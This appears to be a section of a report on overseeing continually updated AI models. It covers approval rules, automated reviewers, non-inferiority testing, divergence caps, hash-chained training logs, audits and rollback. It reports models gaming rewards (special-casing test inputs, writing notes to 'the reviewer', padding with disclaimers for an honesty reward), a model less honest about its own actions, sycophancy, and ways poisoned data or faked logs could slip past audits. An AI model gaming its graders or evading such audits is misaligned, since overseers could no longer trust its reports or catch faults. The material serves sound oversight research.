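A routine update had included a change to the training objective. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, and neither account mentions a separate decision about the new reward. A reviewer who listed the changes and asked whether any of them altered the reward or the source of feedback would have singled out the new reward. Whoever had to approve it could then have asked how a flattering answer would score against an honest one, which would have suggested the missing test. This is easy to say in hindsight, and that person might still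 have approved the signal, which OpenAI describes as often useful.

The update had several human reviewers, but their doubts had no formal weight, whereas the test results came as numbers that favoured release. OpenAI then promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to list known limitations when it announces even small updates. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. This suggests that behaviour can now delay a release there.

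The shorter account also cited too much attention to short-term feedback as a cause and included a promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The new weighting is another change to what training rewards, so it needs the same scrutiny as the change it corrects.

### What automated reviewers catch

People cannot read a million training examples a week, so other models do most of the reading in a batch review. These models can look for bad data, broken tasks and graders that reward cheating. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases recommend that agents clean training data alongside manual review.

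Anthropic has used automated review on all its training environments, both before and during training. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to rule on each one the system flagged. In April it stopped all changes to the environments it used for production models for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze suggests that a developer with automated reviewers still has to limit how fast it makes changes.

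Published error rates vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that examines both the training data and the resulting model to find customers trying to make a model harmful. The agent caught about half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models could spot reward hacking in 517 transcripts of coding work, 249 of them innocent. On a score that counts both misses and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, got 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Newer models may do better, but the gain from comparison is useful for batch review, which can give the reviewer many transcripts at once. Comparison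 worked best when most of the transcripts in a group were innocent, so a reviewer could do worse when a hack has become common.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked reviewers' opinions by running code. In this kind of training, a model repairs a program and earns a reward if its repair passes the tests. Rajan examined 873 rewarded repairs from the training data of an open coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the repaired program behaved differently from a correctly repaired one on a case that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, and a model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of all 873 repairs to be wrong. One of these treated the test's exact input as a special case.

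Rajan also had models write extra tests to close such loopholes, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct repair. Another model judged whether a new test would stop a particular cheat. Even after Rajan removed the tests that rejected the correct repair, the judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 verdicts (38%) that could be checked by running the code. The sample is small and an older model wrote the tests, but reviewers should still run a program instead of asking a model when the program can settle the question.

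### Shared blind spots and human audits

An automated reviewer often comes from the same family as the model whose data it checks, so it may overlook the same things. Deshpande and colleagues found that the models they tested had much more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with hacks visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both. A second model might therefore not catch what the first one misses. All the reviewers in Rajan's study were also models, and no person labelled any of the cases.

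Models can also learn to impress a reviewer. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. A reviewer built from a similar model might well have counted the disclaimers in the model's favor. A developer should also be careful about using the reviewer's verdicts in the reward, because the model could then learn to satisfy the reviewer.

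The usual reply is that people can audit a sample of the reviewer's decisions. This is realistic, since checking 200 decisions is far less work than checking a million examples, but the sample has to include cases the reviewer passed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in coding agents, found model judges highly effective. But people checked only 27 problems, nearly all of them flagged by a judge or an automated test, and the study assumed the rest were clean. It therefore provides much more evidence about false alarms than about misses.

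According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automatic screen to a second reviewer. Activity from its most advanced training runs goes straight to the second reviewer. That reviewer is also a model, so people would still need to check some of its decisions. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI's monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers, a substantial increase but less than a developer might fear.

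An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) suggests that auditing only some answers can work almost as well as auditing all of them. A small language model had to replace a series of digits according to rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. With ordinary training, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. When the researchers audited every answer that the grader accepted and corrected the training accordingly, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. However, a correct answer is easy to define in this task, and an auditor judging whether advice is too flattering will make more mistakes.

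If bad examples are rare, a random sample may contain hardly any. A developer can then test an automated reviewer with planted bad examples, much as it can test people with bad checkpoints. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, it probably misses many similar examples in the real data. The test covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, so it cannot replace the random sample.

Auditors can also overrule correct decisions. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags from automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reasonable criteria would require staff to attach evidence, such as the raw log or the result of running the code, and have a colleague outside the training team check some of the dismissals.

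## Keeping many small approvals from adding up to a large change

A careful reviewer can still approve a slightly worse model, because no test can show that two models are exactly equally good. The reviewer can only require a new version to be close enough in quality to an earlier one. One small decline does little harm, but over a year of updates a model can get much worse even if every update passed.

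### Testing that a new version is no worse

An update can be worth releasing even if it doesn't raise a model's score. A checkpoint trained on another week of feedback may be useful just because it can answer questions about a new software library, provided it hasn't lost anything important. The usual tool for detecting such losses is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Medical researchers use these tests to show that a cheaper or gentler drug works nearly as well as an existing one.

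The developer measures the difference in scores and then allows for chance. At an error rate of 5%, the new version passes if

*new score − old score − 1.645 × standard error > −margin*

The standard error is the typical gap between the measured difference and the true one, and it shrinks as the test gets larger. Suppose the margin is 1 point and the new version scores 0.2 points lower. With a standard error of 0.4, the left side is about −0.86, so the version passes. With a smaller test and a standard error of 0.6, the left side is about −1.19 and the same version fails, so a developer with too little data can't release the update.

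A model can get steadily worse over a series of such tests even if each test works as intended. If each update lowers the model's score by 0.1 point and the developer compares each version only with the one before it, every update passes because its loss is within the margin. After 50 updates, the model is 5 points worse.

Mistaken approvals also add up. The 5% error rate means that a version exactly one margin worse than the old one has a 5% chance of passing. If every update were that bad, the chance of at least one false pass would be 51% after 14 tests and 92% after 50. Over a year at Composer's fastest pace, about 88 of 1,752 updates would pass. Most real updates are better than that, so the actual number of false passes should be much lower.

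If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, the latest in a long line may be much worse than the original. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep.

### Six approval rules in simulation

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, tested whether bio-creep would also affect medical software that its maker may update under a plan approved in advance. They simulated a maker that keeps proposing new versions of a program that distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones. They measured each version's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

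They ran each simulation 50 times and compared six rules. One rule approved every proposal, and another never changed the program. Two used ordinary tests with a 5% error rate, one comparing each proposal with the last approved version and the other with the first version. The last two, called here the count rule and the ratio rule, were designed to control errors over the whole series of proposals.

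In one simulation, the program got gradually worse over 200 rounds. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching each time. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the version in use, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Comparing proposals with the last approved version led to about nine accepted updates and a drop of about 7 points on both measures. Comparing them with the first version limited the loss to about 1 point.

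A different simulation showed the weakness of comparing every proposed version with the first. The proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse and better in stretches of ten. The original program had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so even after the maker had a much better version, the rule accepted weaker ones that still beat the original. Sensitivity ended at 74.9%, about 5 points lower than under the rule that compared proposals with the last approved version.

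| Rule | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Alternating quality: final sensitivity | Steady retraining: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Count rule | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
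| Ratio rule | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Only the count and ratio rules did well in both of the first two columns. The last column comes from a simulation in which the maker retrained the same program on a growing set of data, so most proposals were real improvements. Every rule that allowed changes eventually reached a sensitivity of 95% or 96%. But the count and ratio rules, which are stricter, took longer, and their average sensitivity over the whole run was almost 10 percentage points lower than if the maker had released everything.

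### How the two stricter rules work

The count rule treats an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, not just the latest. It therefore tests each proposal against the earlier versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. This prevents a gradual decline, because a version 6 points below the original fails even if it is only 1 point below its predecessor.

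The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2. Each proposal's test gets a share of that allowance as its error rate, which would be about 1.3% (0.2 ÷ 15) if the shares were equal. Once a test is more than 15 rounds old, its share can be used again.

Without this renewal, the allowance would run out and the rule would eventually approve almost nothing. But a developer who renews it every 15 rounds has no fixed allowance for the whole year. A series of 1,752 updates contains about 117 stretches of 15, so the rule would permit up to 23 bad approvals.

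The ratio rule lets the maker earn a larger allowance. It keeps a list of benchmarks, which are approved versions that have each proved better than the benchmark before them. Within the window, it requires

*expected bad approvals ÷ (1 + expected new benchmarks) ≤ 0.2*

With no new benchmarks, the limit is 0.2 bad approvals, and with four, it is 1. A maker can't raise the limit by switching back and forth between two equally good versions, because neither would prove better than the other. In most of the simulations, the ratio rule did about as well as the count rule, because the program rarely improved fast enough to raise the limit much.

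### When conditions change

These guarantees assume that the patients stay the same. In the last simulation by Feng and colleagues, the accuracy of different versions rose and fell at different times, so a version that was worse on average could look better when the maker tested it. The count rule approved less than one update per run on average, yet final accuracy was about 63%, compared with 77% for the program that never changed. Part of this gap depends on when the simulation stopped, and the gap averaged over the run was about 2.5 points.

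Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes choosing the approval rule itself from experience. A program follows several rules at once and gives each a weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by

*exp(−learning rate × loss)*

and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. With a learning rate of 1.6, two equally weighted rules that lose 0.1 and 0.3 in a round end up with weights of about 0.58 and 0.42. The set always includes a rule that makes no prediction, for example by referring the patient to a doctor, at a fixed cost. If conditions change by no more than a known amount each round, the program can keep its average loss below that fixed cost plus a margin.

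This method, when given 12 rules to choose from, did at least as well as the best of four fixed rules in all four simulated settings. No fixed rule did well in all four. Repeated tests worked when conditions were stable but did badly when conditions changed just after an approval.

Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records to predict deaths in hospital. The average loss was about 0.08 with the new method and 0.075 when every retrained model was used immediately. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade, so refusing all updates is not safe either.

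This method would be hard to apply to a chatbot. A coding assistant can decline to make a suggestion, but the method also needs a representative sample of cases with known right answers in every round. It controls only one measure, while a language model developer has to watch several.

### A fixed reference and a total error allowance

Tolerated losses stop adding up if the developer compares every update with the same reference model. With a margin of 0.1 point, the most a series of *n* correct approvals can lose is

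*compared with the previous version: n × 0.1 points*

*compared with a fixed reference: 0.1 points*

The developer can also protect later improvements by adding a second reference, the best version so far. A new version should replace this reference only if it tests better. If testing "no worse" were enough, the reference could drift along with the model.

False passes need a separate remedy. The developer can set a total allowance for the whole series, say 5%, and spend less of it on each successive test:

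*error rate for test t = 0.05 × 6 ÷ (π² × t²)*

This gives 3.0% for the first test, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the rates never add up to more than 5%. The chance of at least one false pass can't exceed their sum, so it stays within 5% however many updates follow. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a decreasing schedule for the same reason. With a constant error rate of 5%, the sum reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer limits the chance of a false pass.

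*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) combines this formula with a limit that stays the same for every update. Its AI analysts decide whether two drug products are equivalent, or whether a company should launch a new product feature. Each analyst should make a false positive decision at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed a change to the analyst in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 20 times. When they accepted every change, the false positive rate reached 9.8% for the drug products and 18.3% for the product features. With their method, it stayed at or below 4.5% for the drug products and 4.4% for the product features.

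The analysts also kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with ideal choices of safe updates. This is encouraging, but Sun and colleagues could simulate as many new studies as they liked and knew the right answer to each, which nobody can do for a question such as whether a chatbot's advice is too flattering.

Other recent methods solve only part of the problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studies agents that improve their own prompts, tools and memory. When an agent kept every change that raised its score on a validation set, 45.59% of the accepted changes made it worse. The paper's method lowered this to 2.78%. It limits the share of accepted updates that are bad, which is less strict than trying to prevent every bad update. But it compares each new version with the one in use, so the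 losses it allows could still add up.

### How many test items each version needs

A stricter error rate requires a larger test. If the old and new versions answer separate sets of questions and both get a share *p* right, each version needs about

*2 × p × (1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ margin²*

test items. Here z₁ depends on the error rate (1.645 for 5%) and z₂ on the power, which is the chance that an equally good version passes (0.84 for 80%). The table assumes a 90% pass rate, a margin of 1 point and 80% power.

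| How the developer sets the error rate | Error rate for the test | Items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 5% | 11,000 |
| 5% divided equally over 20 tests | 0.25% | 24,000 |
| 5% divided equally over 1,752 tests | 0.003% | 43,000 |
| Decreasing schedule, at test 1,752 | 0.000001% | 75,000 |

Dividing the allowance by 1,752 makes each test only about four times as large, but the total number of test items is a bigger problem. If every test used new items, the developer would need about 75 million a year for the new versions alone. A developer that tested one release a week would need 28,000 per version, or about 1.5 million a year.

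The decreasing schedule best suits a series of tests with no planned end. From the 33rd test on, it is stricter than an equal division over 1,752 tests, and at one update every five hours, the 33rd test comes within a week. The example plan for CodeBot expires after 20 releases, so an equal division would suit it better.

That plan has a different weakness: its 1,000 coding tasks are too few to check reliably that the coding score falls at most 1 point below the reference model's. If each version had its own 1,000 tasks and a 90% pass rate, a version exactly as good as the reference would pass a non-inferiority test, which allows for chance, only about 18% of the time. The developer could compare the raw scores without allowing for chance, but then many versions that were more than a point worse would pass.

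A better solution is to give both versions the same tasks, because tasks that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference. If their results differ on 4% of tasks, the developer needs about 2,500 tasks instead of 11,000 at a 5% error rate, and 9,500 instead of 43,000 at the strictest equal division.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) develops this idea for models that choose from a fixed set of answers. If two versions give different answers to only 0.5% of requests, their accuracy can't differ by more than 0.5 percentage points, so nobody has to look up the right answers. In experiments that replayed updates to real models, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When labels were needed, the method typically used 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything in a sample.

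Balachandran spreads one error allowance over the whole series of updates and says this rules out bio-creep, the gradual decline that can occur when each new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. This limits false passes, but each comparison is with the previous version, so the losses that the margin permits can still add up. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its guarantees don't cover open-ended writing.

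A model also has to pass several tests at once. CodeBot's plan applies four limits under each of two system prompts, which makes eight tests. If an acceptable version has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all eight only 17% of the time. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) found the same effect in simulations that required a model to pass separately for each group of cases. But the developer doesn't have to divide the error rate among the eight tests, because a version that breaks a limit can be approved only if it passes the test it should fail, which happens at most 5% of the time.

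### Using the same test set again

Tests this large are expensive, so developers tend to reuse them. The training team learns something about the test from each result, and later versions of the model can come to fit the test's particular questions.

This can happen even when a developer learns only whether each change passed or failed, as *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) showed in a simulation. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA. The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so any change would make it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on one test set of 100 cases and, whenever one passed, went further in the same direction.

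When each test had a 10% error rate, the developer approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. In the tests, the model appeared to improve by at least 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it actually became worse by 0.025 on average.

The standard correction divides the error allowance among all the tests the developer might have run. Since each pass or fail can lead to a different next proposal, 15 rounds allow for 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different tests. Dividing a 10% allowance among them prevents overfitting but makes every test extremely strict. In a simulation where most changes were improvements, only two updates passed on average under this correction.

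Feng and colleagues got better results by passing the allowance from each approved update on to later tests and accounting for how similar the versions were. Their best method approved 5.5 updates on average and ended with a score of 0.80 instead of 0.75. It required the developer to specify in advance how the model would normally be retrained, and its tests were least strict for updates that stayed close to that plan, which gives developers a practical reason to write a precise one.

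Making one test set last for 1,752 updates would be much harder, because the number of possible tests would have 528 digits. Gao and colleagues instead raise the passing threshold when a test item is more likely to have been used before. But the developer has to choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee fails if it is too small. Sun and colleagues use new data every time, noting that a model could otherwise decide every stored case correctly and every other case wrongly.

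*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sports data and revises its own components. In each round, it picks the best candidate, tries to simplify it, and accepts the simpler version if its score falls by no more than a set amount. It measures the drop on the same held-out questions it used to pick the candidate. Over many rounds, these small losses could add up, while reusing the questions could make them less reliable for detecting the losses.

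### Limiting the total change in behaviour

Even a large, fresh test covers only the behaviours that someone thought to measure. A developer can also limit how much a model's outputs change overall, whether for better or worse. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*KL(new, old) = sum over all outputs x of new(x) × ln(new(x) ÷ old(x))*

new(x) and old(x) are the probabilities that the new and old versions give output x. If the old version refuses a request 50% of the time and the new one refuses it 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.02. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

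Suppose a developer allows a divergence of at most 0.001 per update. It is tempting to conclude that 100 updates can add up to at most 0.1, but this is wrong. The simplest case is a model whose output is a single number that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If updates move the average but not the spread, then

*KL = (shift in the average)² ÷ (2 × variance)*

For a bell curve with a variance of 1, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a shift of about 0.045 in the average. After 100 such steps in the same direction, the average has moved by about 4.5, and the old and new curves barely overlap. The divergence from the original is then 10, because it grows with the square of the number of steps (100² × 0.001).

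If the steps went randomly up or down, the expected divergence after 100 updates would be 0.1. But a model that trains on the same reward every day may well keep moving in one direction, as Composer did when it learned to ask questions instead of editing code. The developer should measure and cap the total divergence from a fixed reference model. In the example, a cap of 0.1 would stop the updates after ten steps in the same direction.

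Even a total cap can allow a dangerous change that affects only rare requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is for help with a weapon, and the model goes from helping 1% of the time to helping 99% of the time. The divergence on those requests is about 4.5, but averaged over all requests it is only 0.000045, which would fit easily within the cap for a single update. The developer therefore also needs to test the model separately on dangerous requests.

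A cap on total change eventually blocks good updates too, since a model can't keep improving without moving away from its reference version. At that point, someone has to evaluate the current version in full and decide whether it should become the new reference. Feng and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019, because their count and ratio rules could not control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They wrote that anyone who wants both lasting control and fast approval may need more than an automatic rule. For example, experts could do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between. A model that changes every five hours would need this analysis far more often, and its developer could use the cap to decide when.

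## Logging updates so that they can be traced and undone

A cap on total change can halt a series of updates, but the developer needs a record of every update to find which one caused a problem or to restore an earlier version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests making such logs compulsory for models that learn in use. It points out that incidents become harder to explain when the cause could lie in the original training, later learning, or both. A log is only useful if an investigator can trace a fault with it and an outsider can check that it is accurate.

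### What to record

One log entry per checkpoint is enough. Saving the weights after every gradient step would take an enormous amount of storage, and anyone with the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the random seeds can recompute the steps in between. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the order of the training examples, so the same seed always produces the same choices.

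This invented entry is for CodeBot:

| Field | Specimen entry | Question it answers after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and parent | Release 12 (hash 7c1e…); parent: release 11 (hash 90ab…) | Which version came before, and can we go back to it? |
| Data | Batches 2,310 to 2,316 (hash d4f0…); reactions to release 11, 2–8 March | What did the model learn from, and which other checkpoints used the same data? |
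| Objective version | Reward 3.2, grader 1.8, grading rules 5 | Had anyone changed what training rewards? |
| Code and settings | Code version 5e2b…; learning rate 0.00001; 1,400 gradient steps; system prompt 14 | Was this the usual process? |
| Random seeds | Data order 48151; training 62342 | Can someone repeat the run? |
| Test results | Coding 0.2 points below the reference model; complied with 1.8% of harmful requests; refused 6.4% of harmless ones | What did the developer know before release? |
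| Authorisation | Release rule 7 of the approved plan; batch review signed by A. Rivera | Who decided, or which rule applied? |
| Deployment | 1% of users from 9 March, everyone from 10 March | Who used this version, and when? |
| Previous entry | Hash 3fa8… | Has anyone altered the log? |

Suppose a model gets a new checkpoint every five hours, and users report a fault that was not there a week ago. Staff can test the middle one of the week's 34 checkpoints to learn which half contains the change, then repeat this on that half until they find the first faulty checkpoint. They would need at most six tests, or eleven for a full year's 1,752 checkpoints. This works if the developer still has the checkpoints and the fault persists once it appears.

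The log entry for the checkpoint where a fault first appears lists what was new, but that doesn't prove what caused the fault. A batch of data may do harm only in combination with something the model learned months earlier. To test whether a batch contributed, staff can retrain from the parent checkpoint without it and see whether the fault goes away.

### How hash chaining exposes changes to a log

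A log is of little use if someone can quietly rewrite it after an accident. Hash chaining makes this detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a file that differs by one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The chain works as follows:

1. The developer writes the first entry and computes its hash.
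2. The developer copies that hash into the second entry and then computes the hash of the whole second entry.
3. Each later entry likewise includes the hash of the one before it, so the latest hash depends on everything in the log.
4. After each entry, the developer sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, who stores it with the date.
5. To check the log, an auditor recomputes all the hashes from the beginning and compares the last one with the outsider's copy.

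A toy hash function shows why a change can't stay hidden. Each entry is a number, the starting hash is 0, and each new hash is the remainder when 31 × previous hash + entry is divided by 97. The entries 12, 45 and 30 give the hashes 12, 29 and 56. If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the hashes become 13, 60 and 47, and the last one no longer matches the 56 that the outsider holds. A forger could soon find a change that still ends in 56, because the toy function has only 97 possible hashes, but real hash functions have far too many for this search to be practical.

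The fourth step is essential because a developer who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every hash after it. Even with this step, the chain only protects entries from later changes and doesn't detect ones that were false when the developer wrote them.

The log only needs to contain hashes of the checkpoints and data. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) arranges such hashes in a tree by combining them in pairs until only one is left. An auditor can then check one batch out of a million against that single hash using about 20 others.

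### Checking the log by rerunning part of the training

To find out whether an entry was true when it was written, an outsider has to check the training itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments might do this for very large training runs. The developer keeps a transcript of the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. At first it hands over only the hashes of these files, which commit it to that transcript. Later, the developer loads the files themselves onto an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. The auditor then picks a saved checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the one in the transcript.

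The two never match exactly, because small hardware differences build up even when a computer repeats the same training. The auditor therefore has to allow some error. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure it as

*error = distance from the rerun's end to the recorded end ÷ distance the rerun moved the weights*

If the rerun moves the weights by 10 units and ends 0.2 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 0.2/10, or 0.02. If the developer skipped the training and recorded the starting checkpoint as the final one, the error is 1.

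Nguyen and colleagues reran ten random segments from each of many training runs, some of which were partly faked. They caught every run that was half fake, but between 31% and 49% of the runs that were one-tenth fake passed, mostly because none of the ten segments came from the fake part. Hardware randomness also allowed one cheat to pass, because the permitted error for an image classifier had to be as high as 0.84 in some cases. A segment with only 35 genuine gradient steps out of 50 passed with an error of 0.58. These networks had at most about 500,000 weights, so the results are weak evidence of how large the error would be for a language model.

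*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a check that takes less computation than rerunning the training. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades, so an auditor can test whether each checkpoint does especially well on the data that supposedly came just before it. Testing on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The check exposes made-up checkpoints and skipped data, but it can't find secret extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to try. Rerunning the right segment does reveal extra data, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would probably escape notice, and someone planting a hidden weakness might add only a few poisoned examples.

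To stop a developer from inventing a dataset that leads to the same weights, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the data, so that any change to the data also changes their order. The developer therefore needs all the data before training starts, which is another difficulty for continuous learning. They say the method doesn't apply to online or reinforcement learning, but they sketch a version for developers who collect one batch, train on it and then collect the next, which would suit CodeBot's nightly training. Cursor also collects users' reactions before training on them, so the idea might extend to Composer, but nobody has shown this.

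*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more recent system that builds the log during training. A program running alongside the training adds a signed record to a hash chain for every gradient step and reruns a random 1% of the steps. For models with up to 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. But the fast version assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university group submitting to a leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma have in mind, but it is harder to justify for a large company under investigation.

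Shavit proposed having the chips themselves save hashes of the weights at random moments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that this was one to five years away.

### Proving what happened without showing the data

Both the low-compute check and the reruns can expose the developer's data and weights, unless they run on a computer that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting a developer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that keeps the training examples hidden but fails if the developer uses a forbidden example, skips a gradient step or changes a setting.

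The obstacle is the time a proof takes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one gradient step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the 936 gradient steps that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used to teach a model one task would take 31 to 62 hours. CodeBot's developer might manage that once a week, but Cursor could not do it every five hours.

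Proving only a result takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a particular checkpoint gets a claimed score on texts chosen by an auditor, and the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the model trained. Xia and colleagues report that a proof takes a little over two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. An outsider could use this method to confirm some of the test results in a log, but not the data field.

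### How many updates to audit

An auditor can check only some of the updates, whatever the method. If a share *p* of them is bad, a random sample of *n* misses them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a chance *c* of catching at least one, the auditor needs

*n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

| Share of updates that are bad | Sample for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
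| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a very long log and a check that recognises every bad update it examines. If the check recognises only 80% of them, the auditor needs to check 373 updates instead of 299.

The last row requires more updates than the 1,752 that Composer would produce in a year at its fastest pace. If exactly one of those updates is bad, checking 100 at random would find it 5.7% of the time (100 ÷ 1,752), and finding it 95% of the time would require checking 1,665. Nguyen and colleagues' ten draws would also include a particular altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

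Random audits are good at finding common faults, such as a team that regularly skips a test. To find a single poisoned batch, an auditor should look first at updates that followed a new data source, made unusually large changes to the weights or shifted a test result. Some of the sample should stay random, because a dishonest developer who knows the criteria can avoid them. The auditor should also choose the sample only after the developer has handed over the hashes for the whole period. If the auditor reveals the choices one at a time, a developer who knows that the last one has been made can safely fake the remaining records.

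### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Once staff have found a bad update, the quickest remedy is usually to restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This only works if they have kept one. Shavit notes that a checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. At one terabyte each, a year of checkpoints at Composer's fastest pace would take up 1,752 terabytes. A developer could instead keep every checkpoint from the past week, one a day for the rest of the month and one a month for the rest of the year, about 68 in all. It should also keep the reference model and the last checkpoint before each objective change. CodeBot's plan changes only a small set of LoRA weights, so its developer can keep every checkpoint.

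Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of its original size by recording hashes and then keeping only the checkpoints that the auditor had picked at random. That is enough for an audit, but the remaining checkpoints may not include the version a developer wants to restore.

Suppose update 400 introduced a fault and staff notice it after update 434. Restoring the model to its state after update 399 discards 35 updates and everything useful the model learned from them. The developer can then retrain it on the data from updates 401 to 434, but users produced those data while talking to a faulty model. If the fault was flattery, their ratings may reward more flattery. The data field in the log shows which version users were reacting to, so the developer can leave out reactions to the faulty versions.

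The restored checkpoint also needs the system prompt, filters and tools that it had when it passed its tests, or users will get a combination that nobody has tested. An old version may bring back a security hole that a later update closed, so the developer should run the current safety tests on it before putting it back into use. If the fault that prompted the rollback is serious enough, the developer should switch off the faulty model while the tests run. The developer should log the rollback as a new entry, without changing the old ones.

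Restoring the weights doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Programmers may have put code it wrote into their own products, and other models may have been trained on its output. Inspecting that output may not show whether it is safe to keep, because harmless-looking output can carry hidden traits. The developer can use the deployment field to find users who need a warning, and the data field to find later checkpoints trained on the faulty version's output.

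### Removing a single influence

Unlearning, which means removing one bad influence and keeping everything else the model has learned, would be less wasteful. Even if a developer has logged every weight change, subtracting the change that the bad data caused does not achieve this, because later changes depended on it. Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, the loss is the squared distance between the output and a target, and the learning rate is 0.1. A bad example with a target of 1 moves the weight to 0.2, and then a good example with a target of 0.5 moves it to 0.26. Subtracting the first change leaves 0.06, but training on only the good example would have given 0.10.

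The two results differ because the size of the second gradient step depended on the weight's value after the first. In a language model, thousands of later steps may depend on a bad step in the same way.

The dependable method is to return to the checkpoint from before the bad data and retrain without them. Repeating 35 updates of five hours each would take 175 hours, or just over a week. This is still imperfect for a model like Composer, because some of the later data are reactions to versions trained on the bad batch.

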